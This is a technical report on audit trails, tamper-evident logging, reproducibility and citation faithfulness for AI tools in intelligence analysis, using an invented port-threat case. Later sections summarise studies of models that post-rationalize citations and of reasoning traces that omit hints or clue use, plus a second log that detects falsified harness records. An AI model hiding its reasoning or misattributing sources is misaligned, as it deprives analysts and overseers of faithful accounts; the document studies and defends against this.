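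Designers disagree about whether to keep the *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text a language model writes before or alongside its answer. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out and record the action the model proposed instead. They object that traces vary between models and versions, raise privacy and intellectual-property problems, and may be covered by supplier contracts that forbid customers to log them. Recording the proposed action is probably enough for software that deletes files or sends payments, but it may not be for an assessment, because an assumption such as "the three reports are independent" could appear only in the trace. An agency that follows their design should make the system state such assumptions as separate outputs.

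The invented entry below records the arrival of Report B. Its identifier, time stamp and the two hashes at the end follow the format in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

```
event_id:     port-000212
timestamp:    2026-03-05T09:03:11Z
activity:     update_estimate
agent:        System H 3.2, for analyst 4471
settings:     temperature 0; seed 7; relevance cut-off 0.60
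inputs:       Report A  (hash 5e1c...)
              Report B  (hash 90d7...)
tool_call:    find_duplicates(Report A, Report B) -> no match
assumptions:  reports independent; likelihood ratio 3
output:       25% -> 50%
human_edit:   none
prev_hash:    a41f...
curr_hash:    c07b...
```

The endnote in the previous section gave the settings as "default". The log must include the actual values, since a supplier can change its defaults. The line that begins "assumptions" is the useful one for a reviewer, because it shows the mistake next to the duplicate search that failed to prevent it.

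### Designs for tracing agents, and their cost

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended PROV to AI agents by adding prompts, model calls, responses and tools to the graph, alongside the ordinary data and processing steps. They tried the extension on a workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for printing metal parts. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible adjustments, and an agent using the language model GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next layer, so one bad choice can affect later layers.

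With the graph, an engineer can trace a faulty decision back to the prompt, the response and the sensor data, or forward to everything it affected. An intelligence service would want the forward search too, so that if the port worker turned out to be a fabricator, the service could find every assessment that relied on Report A. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and give no figures for speed or storage.

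Three designs from 2026 do have figures:

| Design | Time to record | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 22 microseconds per event | No figure |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds per event (median) | 512 bytes per event |
| CascadeLedger | 240 microseconds per request (median) | 1,168 bytes per request |

Recording sources and processing steps adds a delay measured in microseconds (millionths of a second), which is negligible because a call to a language model commonly takes a large fraction of a second or more. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that links each conclusion to the retrievals, data transformations, model outputs and any human sign-off behind it. With 100,000 events in the record, tracing the longest possible chain took about a tenth of a second. *CascadeLedger* (2026) covers systems that pass a request between several models, where each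 request produces about four events.

These storage figures are low partly because much of the content is stored elsewhere. AuditWeave can keep a document's hash instead of the document, and CascadeLedger's figure excludes candidate answers that the system has already stored. A million events at 512 bytes each would take up about half a gigabyte, but snapshots of every report, web page and image could need far more.

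Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether separate fields make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack on an agent, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search on the proper field returned only the relevant one. The size of this difference means little, because the team wrote both the incidents and the searches and compared its system with a plain text log instead of a commercial tool. It is still believable that separate fields make searching easier, and an inspector with thousands of entries to read would notice the difference.

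### Detecting changes to the log

Suppose that the port warning fails badly, and somebody at the agency wants the log to show that the analyst opened all three reports. A *hash chain* makes an inserted or altered entry detectable. The program computes each entry's hash from its contents together with the previous entry's hash:

```
hash 1 = H(entry 1, fixed starting value)
hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
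hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)
```

If somebody edits entry 2, its contents no longer produce hash 2. Replacing hash 2 breaks the link to entry 3, and repairing that link breaks the next one, and so on to the end of the log. Nakrani made 2,000 random changes to test logs by editing, deleting, reordering and inserting entries. The check caught every change, as expected from the mathematics.

A person who controls the whole log can still alter an entry undetected by recomputing every later hash, unless someone else holds a copy of a recent hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a public blockchain so that organisations that distrust each other can check it. They project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network. For audits inside one organisation, they think a hash chain is enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. An intelligence service could also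 give copies of the hashes to its inspector general.

A chain is slow to check when an auditor cares about only one entry. A *Merkle tree* solves this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until a single *root* remains. With four entries:

```
left  = H(hash of entry 1, hash of entry 2)
right = H(hash of entry 3, hash of entry 4)
root  = H(left, right)
```

To prove that entry 3 is in a log stored as a four-entry hash tree, the agency supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor recomputes the root hash from these and compares it with the copy lodged earlier, without seeing the other entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was among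 80 million, whereas their tree needed three kilobytes.

Tamper-evident records are well established outside intelligence. According to *Right to History* (2026), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees, protects billions of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued *AI Data Security*, guidance on the data behind AI systems. It recommends cryptographically signed ledgers that users can only add to, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Tamper-evident records still seem uncommon among AI agents, since Wang and colleagues found few reports of them in the work they surveyed.

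### A sealed record can still be false

A hash is computed from whatever the program wrote, whether or not it is true, so System H's entry "reports independent" would always pass every check above, even if the reports were not independent. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could "insert garbage" into their log, and Nakrani assumes that programs record events accurately.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would reveal false records written by a harness, the program that passes messages between a language model and its tools and also writes the log. In 14 runs they made the harness leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain check passed in all 28 runs.

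Researchers also found an unplanted logging fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. If a model requests several tool calls at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply and logs neither the reply nor the refusal. This or a similar omission affected 19 of its 28 runs with one supplier's model, yet the records looked complete. Close reading doesn't reliably reveal problems in records. When the researchers altered 115 other records, panels of three human readers noticed 37% of the changes.

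Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log, written by a separate program that sits between the harness and the model and also watches which processes run. An auditor compares the two logs, and any mismatch points to an omission or a fabricated entry. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The second log needs to be slightly larger than the records it checks, and the team's version was 2.78 times their size. This test is much closer to the real problem than a count of broken hashes, but the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to an analyst's week of work.

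In the port case, a second log could confirm that System H ran its duplicate search and found no match. But Report B would still be a paraphrase of Report A, and discovering that requires information from the foreign service.

### Replaying a log and reproducing an output

An inspector who arrives a year later might want to see the system repeat its work, which can mean replaying the log or reproducing the output. *Replaying* a log means stepping through the stored inputs and outputs in order, without running the model again. It gives the same result every time and is fast, with a median of about one millisecond per request in *CascadeLedger*. *Reproducing* an output means running the model again on the same input and checking whether the new output matches the original, which it often doesn't.

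One reason the same prompt can produce different answers is deliberate randomness. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and usually chooses partly by chance. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical answers.

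Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

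A language model can answer the same question differently because of how computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers change the order of such additions depending on how many users' requests they are processing together, so an analyst's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The difference is usually tiny, but when two words are almost tied, it can determine which one the model writes, and every later word builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or version of the processors could also alter answers, especially in models that write long reasoning traces, because small early differences have more time to grow.

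Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random choices, therefore solves only part of the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes this distinction, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs. OpenAI includes a "system fingerprint" in its answers to help customers track such changes, and this fingerprint belongs in the log next to the model version.

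An agency that runs its own servers can get more repeatable answers. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed fixed whatever the load, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a batch of work took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the throughput penalty as about 61.5%, but that is the increase in time, and the server's output per second fell by about 38%. The paper also describes LLM-42, an alternative that enforces repeatable answers only for the requests that need them. A service could use a similar method for finished assessments and let casual queries run at full speed.

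Without such measures, a failed reproduction is weak evidence against a log. If the inspector reruns the port prompt and gets "unlikely", the original record of "likely" may still be accurate. Several reruns would be more informative, because an answer that keeps switching between the two words was never well founded. A successful reproduction doesn't show that the assessment is right, since a repeatable System H would turn the same three reports into 75% every time. A more useful test is to change "independent" to "one origin" in the logged assumptions and redo the multiplication, which can be done without the language model.

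## Showing the evidence and reasoning to an analyst

An analyst approving a draft won't read a whole log, so someone has to choose which parts to display. The usual choices are cited passages, a map of the argument, a list of what raised or lowered a score, and a step-by-step record of the software's work. Nearly all the systems described below are prototypes, which show that a display can be built but not that it improves analysts' judgment.

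### Drafts with cited passages

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives a language model the passages it finds, and the model drafts its answer from them. The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research magazine, describes systems of this kind that NSA researchers and outside partners built for intelligence analysis. Applied to the port, the steps would be:

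1. *Splitting.* The software cuts every document into passages. In a public test that the NSA team entered, each passage had ten sentences and shared five of them with the next.
2. *Searching.* One method ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Another turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, so a search for "guards' shifts" can also find "night watch rota".
3. *Ranking.* A second model reorders the best candidates, and a filter removes passages that repeat one another.
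4. *Drafting.* The language model receives the top passages, with an instruction to cite them. The public test allowed answers of up to 400 words, citing at most 20 passages.
5. *Attaching.* The screen links each citation to its passage, which the analyst can open.

It isn't clear which search method suits intelligence work. The NSA team had GPT-4o compare answers to 120 questions, and it rated the answer based on semantic search better 56 times and the one based on keyword search better 22 times, with 42 ties. But these were everyday web questions, such as how to tell a dog's age from its teeth. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of search on 415 public reports much closer to what an analyst reads, and keyword search did as well as the best semantic search. However, keyword search was also used to build the test, which may have favoured that method.

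The port draft might now read:

> Members of the group have asked about the guards' shifts (Report A, paragraph 2; Report B, paragraph 1; Report C, paragraph 4). An attack within 30 days is likely (Reports A, B and C).

An analyst can check the first sentence by reading the three paragraphs it cites. The second sentence also has citations, but no report states that an attack is likely. The system inferred that, and the citations don't show how it did so, what the search missed, or what the filter removed. If the filter had identified Report B as a repeat of Report A, it would have prevented some of the double counting, but the same filter could also discard a report from a real second witness.

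The Next Wave shows a prototype that would help with the second sentence. It extracts statements from the sources and the draft, matches them, and colours the draft green for a direct match, purple for a similar meaning and yellow for a statement with no source. "An attack is likely" should come out yellow. The sentence about the shifts would be green, and the lines running from it to all three reports would make its support look stronger than it is.

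Another of the magazine's prototypes answered simple questions well, such as when a flight leaves, but had trouble combining information from different documents. If one document links two people and another links one of them to a third person, the model can miss the indirect connection when it reads the documents in separate batches. The port mistake is of the same kind, because Reports A and C are connected through the official who talked to the journalist.

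The data from Solopova and colleagues allow a rough estimate of checking time. Their reference answers cite 1.55 passages on average, and the average passage has 1,138 characters, or about 190 words. At 240 words a minute, reading the cited passages takes a little over a minute per answer. A page with twenty claims would take about 25 minutes. To see what the model left out, the analyst would have to read all eight passages retrieved for each answer, which would take about two hours for the page.

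### Argument maps and competing hypotheses

An *argument map* is a diagram that links a claim to the evidence, assumptions and objections that bear on it. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, use a language model to build one from a set of documents. The map has six kinds of entry, which come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin:

| Entry | Its job | In the port case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement in dispute | The group will attack the port within 30 days |
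| Grounds | Evidence for the claim | Reports A, B and C |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the evidence relevant | Three independent reports of interest in the guards point to an attack |
| Backing | Support for the rule | Earlier attacks that followed similar questions |
| Qualifier | A limit on the claim | "Likely" |
| Rebuttal | A reason the claim may fail | The men may want jobs as guards |

The mistake is in the warrant. Authors rarely write their warrants down, and GroundWork marks a warrant as inferred when no source states it, so an analyst would see the word "independent" in an entry with no document behind it. But this only works if the model includes that word in the warrant. It could just as easily have written "people who ask about guards often plan attacks", and the map would then look sound despite the mistake.

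The model can only propose entries, and a person has to accept each one. The analyst can also set evidence aside to see which claims the rest still supports. In a legal example, Vink and colleagues removed one inspector general's report and lost half the support for a claim. In a medical example, they coloured the evidence by document and found that 12 of 16 supporting items came from four studies in mice. Colouring by document wouldn't show that three documents in the port case share one origin.

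GroundWork can also produce a table of competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. For the port, with two further rows that nobody has checked yet, it might look like this:

| Evidence | The group plans an attack | The men want jobs as guards | The worker invented the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports A, B and C describe questions about shifts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
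| *To check:* one of the men has applied for a job | Fits only as a cover story | Fits | No bearing |
| *To check:* cameras show the men talking to staff | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |

The reports fit every hypothesis in the table, so they do little to show which one is right. Checking the two unchecked rows would help more, and an analyst could probably settle both with a few phone calls. But the table is crude, because a cell marked "fits" doesn't give a likelihood ratio.

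Vink and colleagues got a similar result when they used such a table to assess whether the United States could close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence described conditions consistent with both answers, so a plain summary could have presented it as support for either one.

CISpaces, an older prototype described in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti et al., 2022), combines argument maps with provenance records. An analyst drags reports into a workspace and connects them with supporting and opposing links, and each item carries its own history in PROV form. The software supplies *critical questions*, which are standard doubts such as whether an expert source is in fact an expert. When an analyst raises one, the software adds an objection to the map, and the argument fails until somebody answers the objection. The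 software then works out which sets of claims can be accepted together and presents each set as a hypothesis.

The demonstration concerns an illness and an explosion in a fictional city, and it starts with three hypotheses. One of them depends on a claim that emergency crews are using local water. The claim's history traces it to a year-old crisis report. After the analyst objects to the report's age, two hypotheses remain, one of which no longer explains the illness.

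CISpaces also has a critical question about whether anything is missing from an item's history, which is the right question to ask about Report B because its history begins at the foreign service. However, CISpaces accepts or rejects claims without giving the whole assessment a probability. If it accepts Report A, it also accepts the attack hypothesis, so the map would show the same result for one witness as for three. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) describes Cogent, an assistant that could show the difference because it rates how strongly each item supports a conclusion and recalculates when the analyst changes an assumption.

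Six British and American analysts evaluated CISpaces by watching a ten-minute video and filling in a questionnaire, without using the tool themselves. They mostly agreed that it would be useful. One described the port problem almost exactly, complaining that "a single piece of information can be reported in different ways" and be mistaken for several. Another thought that building the diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold". Both comments are believable, but six people's reactions to a video are very weak evidence of whether CISpaces would improve an assessment.

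GroundWork's language model builds the map, so the analyst only has to check it. Checking might take minutes for the six entries above and much longer for a large collection. Vink and colleagues showed the system to four professionals, none from intelligence, in guided sessions of about an hour. One, a consultant, wasn't sure the saved effort was worth it, because sorting documents by hand was "my way of learning to understand those documents". An analyst who receives a finished map may know the reports less well than one who built it.

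### What raised or lowered a score

A scoring model produces a number instead of sentences, so there is no claim to attach a citation to. The software can instead list *feature contributions*, the amounts by which each input raised or lowered the score. Suppose that a second program scores people connected with the port from 0 to 100 and refers anyone above 50 to an investigator. The average person scores 20. For one of the two men, the list might be:

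| Input | His value | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that mention him | 3 | 0.5 | 12 | +30 |
| Visits to the port this month | 4 | 2 | 5 | +10 |
| Years of steady work | 3 | 2 | −5 | −5 |

Each contribution is the difference between his value and the average, multiplied by the points per unit. His score is 20 + 30 + 10 − 5 = 55, so the program refers him. The count of reports made the largest contribution, 30 points. If the analyst corrects that count from three to one, its contribution falls to 6 and his score to 31, well below the cut-off.

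The contributions depend on whom the program compares him with. If port staff average six visits a month, comparing him with them means his four visits lower the score by 10 points instead of raising it by 10. The starting score rises from 20 to 40, so the total is still 55. An investigator who reads "visits: +10" could mistake ordinary behaviour for a warning sign.

Many models don't simply add up their inputs. Suppose that a model gives 10 points to someone with no reports and no visits, 20 for visits alone, 30 for a report alone, and 70 for both. If visits come first, they add 10 and the report adds 50. If the report comes first, it adds 20 and the visits add 40. *Shapley values*, a method borrowed from game theory, average over the possible orders:

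visits: (10 + 40) / 2 = 25

report: (50 + 20) / 2 = 35

Together with the starting 10 points, these add up to 70, as they should. But the two averages don't show that the score was high mainly because of the combination.

An analyst can read a short list in less than a minute and quickly spot a wrong value. Finding out whether "3 reports" means three witnesses takes as long as it does with cited passages. The list also doesn't show that a report deserves 12 points. Somebody has to test that on past cases, and there may be few of them because attacks on ports are rare.

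### Reasoning traces and agent records

A language model can also write out its reasoning. One of the prototypes in The Next Wave assigns security classifications to government documents line by line. The model explains each decision and cites the guidance it relied on, so a person can check the explanation against the guidance. This is a good use for a reasoning trace because the guidance is a fixed text. There is no equivalent text for checking a model's reasoning about whether two reports from a port are independent.

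When an agent does the work in several steps, the display can list the steps as well. For System H, it might show:

```
1  search     "armed group port guards"  -> Reports A, B, C
2  compare    A with B, A with C         -> no match
3  reasoning  "The reports agree and are independent."
4  calculate  1/9 x 3 x 3 x 3            -> 3 to 1, or 75%
5  draft      "An attack is likely."
```

An analyst can repeat steps 1, 2 and 4 and see whether the results match. Step 3 can't be checked this way and may not be faithful, but it is still the step to question.

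An analyst can read each of the five lines in a few seconds. Reading every step of a 300-step agent run would take 50 minutes at ten seconds a step, and most of the steps would be routine.

Some systems use several agents and compare their findings. Scientific American describes Farscape, a set of tools from the Georgia Tech Research Institute for judging scientific claims. Its agents gather information, rank the evidence and evaluate the claim, and the software combines their results into an overall rating. If three agents each read a different port report and all predicted an attack, their agreement would repeat the original mistake. No single agent's record of its steps would reveal the problem, so the analyst would need to see where the agents' sources overlapped.

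### IARPA's REASON programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has tried a less demanding kind of display. Its REASON programme aims to build software that comments on a draft while the analyst writes it. The programme's web page, *REASON*, compares the software to a grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning. It is meant to point out relevant evidence the analyst has missed, including contrary evidence, and to identify weak arguments, without writing the report or adding to the analyst's workload.

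IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the case of "Curveball" as a reason for the programme. Curveball, as he was code-named, was a fabricator who supplied nearly all the American intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence that he was making things up. A good comment on the port draft would be "Reports A and B share unusual details. Do they have separate sources?" An analyst could read it in seconds and would know what to ask the foreign service.

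IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the technology and have an independent team test whether it led to better reports, but said there was "no guarantee of success". Proposals were due in May 2023, so the work may run into 2027. The programme's page gives no results and no evaluation appears to be public, so for now REASON is evidence only of what the intelligence agencies want.

### Replacing the report with a record

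All of these displays accompany a report or a score. The practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief propose replacing the finished report as the main product with a structured record of the analysis, which an analyst keeps up to date and a reader can search and question. The record would hold each judgment about a source's reliability, the weight of its information and its links to other events. Software could then produce a different view for each reader.

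Analysts would record each judgment when they made it and never revise it afterwards, so that the service could score it once the outcome was known. The practitioners suggest the *Brier score*, which for a single event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0. Lower is better:

| Forecast | If no attack happens | If an attack happens |
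|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

If the group did attack the port, the badly founded 75% would get the better score. Its weakness would show only over many cases. Where 25% is the correct figure, forecasts of 75% average a worse score (0.4375) than forecasts of 25% (0.1875). The record would then help the service identify which judgments caused the bad forecasts. The practitioners say that their design doesn't in itself make analysts more accurate. It also can't recover a judgment that nobody made, and in the port case nobody asked whether the reports were independent.

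The main objection is that a fuller record may bury the few items that matter. A separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts prevent information overload by selecting the key reports and leaving out unnecessary detail. It adds that very polished graphics can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. An argument map could easily have this effect. The article doesn't oppose keeping records, since it calls for tradecraft standards to cover prompts and the reasons for choosing a model.

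The two positions are compatible if the service keeps everything and shows very little at first. The hard part is choosing what to show. One reasonable rule is to put first the assumptions that would change the answer most if they were wrong. For the port, the software could vary each assumption in turn:

| Change to the assumptions | New estimate | Official term |
|---|---|---|
| The three reports share one origin | 25% | unlikely |
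| Each report doubles the odds instead of tripling them | 47% | roughly even chance |
| The starting chance was 5%, not 10% | 59% | likely |

An analyst could read this table in half a minute, and the first row is the one to investigate. The software can vary only the assumptions it has recorded, and somebody has to choose the alternatives. For example, a starting chance of 1% would give a result of 21%, and that row would then come first.

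## Tests of whether displayed evidence is complete and faithful

A display that links each sentence to a passage can mislead an analyst in three ways:

- *The passage doesn't support the claim.* The port draft might state that the two men asked about the guards' weapons and cite Report A, which mentions only their shifts.
- *The passage supports the claim but didn't produce it.* The model might have learned in training that the group attacks ports, written that down, and then cited a report that happens to agree.
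- *The software found contrary evidence and left it out.* It might have retrieved a job application from one of the men and never mentioned it.

An analyst can catch the first failure by reading the passage, but catching the second requires an experiment on the software, and catching the third requires a log of everything the software retrieved.

### Citation precision and citation recall

*Citation precision* is the share of citations whose passage supports the claim next to it. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited passages fully support. Suppose that the port draft has four sentences:

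| Sentence | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members of the group have asked about the guards' shifts. | A, B, C | 3 | Yes |
| A port employee reported the questions. | A | 1 | Yes |
| The group attacked another port last year. | None | 0 | No |
| An attack within 30 days is likely. | A, B, C | 0 | No |

precision = 4/7 = 57%

recall = 2/4 = 50%

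Software can raise its precision by citing less. If it drops the three citations from the draft's last sentence, precision becomes 4/4, or 100%, while recall stays at 50%.

Recall also depends on which sentences need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a language model to decide this. An uncited factual claim scores zero, but a sentence that only summarises claims already cited needs no citation. The model could easily classify "an attack is likely" as such a summary. Recall would then rise to 2/3 (67%), and the most important sentence would no longer be tested. If the analyst also found a source for the earlier attack, the draft would score 100% on both measures even though the 75% estimate would still be wrong.

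### Scores for research agents and search systems

The largest public measurements come from *research agents*, which search the web in several rounds and write long reports with citations. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research services. They split each answer into statements and had a language model judge which of the listed sources supported each one. Their "citation accuracy" is the same as citation precision. These are the results for the research agents and for GPT-5's ordinary web search, as of August 2025:

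| Service | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Even GPT-5 Deep Research, which had the best result in the table, averaged roughly 15 relevant statements per answer with no support in any of the answer's sources. Its answers averaged about 142 statements, of which about 124 were relevant.

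The figures in the other rows are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its table. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile because they imply that nearly all of its accurate citations belonged to statements the audit counted as irrelevant. The judge's verdicts on 100 statements correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts.

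Other tests from 2025 gave somewhat higher scores. In *ReportBench* (2025), which uses academic survey tasks, 78.9% of the cited statements in OpenAI's reports and 72.9% of those in Gemini's matched their sources. In a separate check of factual accuracy, over 90% of each system's uncited statements were correct, but a true statement can easily have the wrong citation.

Rankings also change from test to test. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), whose 100 tasks many later studies reuse, found Perplexity's agent clearly more accurate in its citations than OpenAI's. DeepTRACE found the reverse. The two tests used different questions, and DeepTRACE tested a newer OpenAI model, so neither ranking is a safe guide for choosing a system.

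On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity's service, the best system scored 65% for citation quality, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). DRACO has its own scoring scheme, so this result doesn't clearly show an improvement or a decline from earlier scores.

For someone building a system, it is more useful to know where the errors arise. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced them through three leading open-source research systems on 20 tasks. Each system passes its findings between several agents, and the researchers compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received. They distinguished four errors:

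- The agent's input doesn't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The sentence has lost its citation.
- The sentence keeps only some of the citations it needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copies extracts from single documents made mistakes in 3.8% of sampled sentences, while the component that summarises several documents together made mistakes in 62%. The main agent, which assembles the text, introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. Giving it the original extracts instead of another agent's notes, and telling it to avoid uncited material, raised citation recall by about five points. The automatic checker agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences, but the gap between the two components is so wide that it would probably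 remain with a better checker. System H has to combine three documents in its work on the port, which is the more error-prone kind of task.

### Whether the cited source produced the answer

A model asked for Germany's capital may answer "Berlin" and cite a passage that says so. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this citation *correct* because the passage supports the answer, but *faithful* only if the passage also helped to cause the answer. The model may have produced the answer from its training and then found a passage that agreed, which the paper calls *post-rationalization*.

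Some systems are designed to write the whole answer first and add citations in a separate step. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared that order with citing during writing on four datasets, and found a trade-off between how many claims received a citation and how many citations were correct. An analyst can still use a citation added afterwards to check a claim, but a reviewer can't use it to find out where the claim came from.

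Wallat and colleagues devised a test for systems that cite as they write, and found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with a control:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from the answer to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite.
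3. The model answers again. The passage that really supports the answer is still there.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead.

Citations moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on questions about web pages. Three agents with extra training that rewarded right answers did no better. The study would probably have detected a difference of seven points or more.

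The models were small, with seven billion parameters. The test is also imperfect because the planted words partly state the answer, so the doctored passage does support it a little. A citation that moves to the doctored passage is good evidence that the model matches words carelessly, but weaker evidence that it never used the original passage.

A more direct test is to remove a source and run the system again. Removing any one of Reports A, B and C lowers System H's estimate from 75% to 50%, so all three citations are faithful, even though the estimate is wrong.

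A better system, one that recognised that the reports had one origin, would look worse on this test. Its estimate would stay at 25% after any one report was removed, because the other two contain the same story. A tester who removed one report at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, since only removing all three would bring the estimate back to 10%. Testers should therefore also remove groups of sources that may share an origin, although they first have to suspect which ones do.

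The published removal test closest to threat assessment concerns money-laundering alerts, which resemble risk scores. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) removed a critical item of evidence and checked whether the model revised its reasons and citations to match. Ordinary retrieval scored 0.57 for faithfulness, and adding checks on what would have changed the decision raised the score to 0.76. Even at the higher score, investigators would still see a fair number of citations to evidence that the model didn't depend on.

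Testers can also alter a source. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave seven open models the facts of legal cases and asked for a verdict under a named law or precedent. They then swapped the legal authority for an unrelated one and kept the facts the same. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but the verdict changed far less often:

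| Type of case | Verdicts that changed after the swap |
|---|---|
| European human rights and US Supreme Court cases | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| Matching a precedent to its holding | 0.0% to 21.7% |

An unchanged verdict can be reasonable, since two laws can lead to the same result. In the precedent test, the researchers replaced only the name of the case and left the surrounding legal text in place, so a sensible reader might also have kept the same answer. Most comparisons used only 30 cases per model. Still, the study shows that naming the right law is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it.

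### What reasoning traces leave out

Researchers usually test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model then switches to A, they check whether its trace mentions the professor. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) drew wide attention to traces that omit such hints. In that study, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

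Later results vary widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models in 41,832 runs and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Part of this variation may come from how the rates were measured. When Young classified the same 10,276 traces in three ways, the rates differed by as much as 12.9 points.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models a description of a person's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a tool result. Among answers that followed the preferences, every model's trace recorded the decision to do so less often when the description came from a tool, by 8 to 77 points. System H would receive all three of its reports through tools, so its traces might omit their influence in the same way. However, those reports are about a port,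 not a person's preferences, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison with factual evidence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that researchers hold reasoning traces to too strict a standard, because an incomplete trace can still contain enough for a reader to find a problem. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), models received mathematics problems too hard for them, with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for using it. A second model that read the traces without seeing the clues detected 99.3% of clue use, including nearly all use of simple clues that the traces often failed to mention.

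The port case supports this argument. System H might never write "the reports are independent", because it can assume this without writing it down. But if its trace contains 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3, an analyst can see that it counted three reports and ask why.

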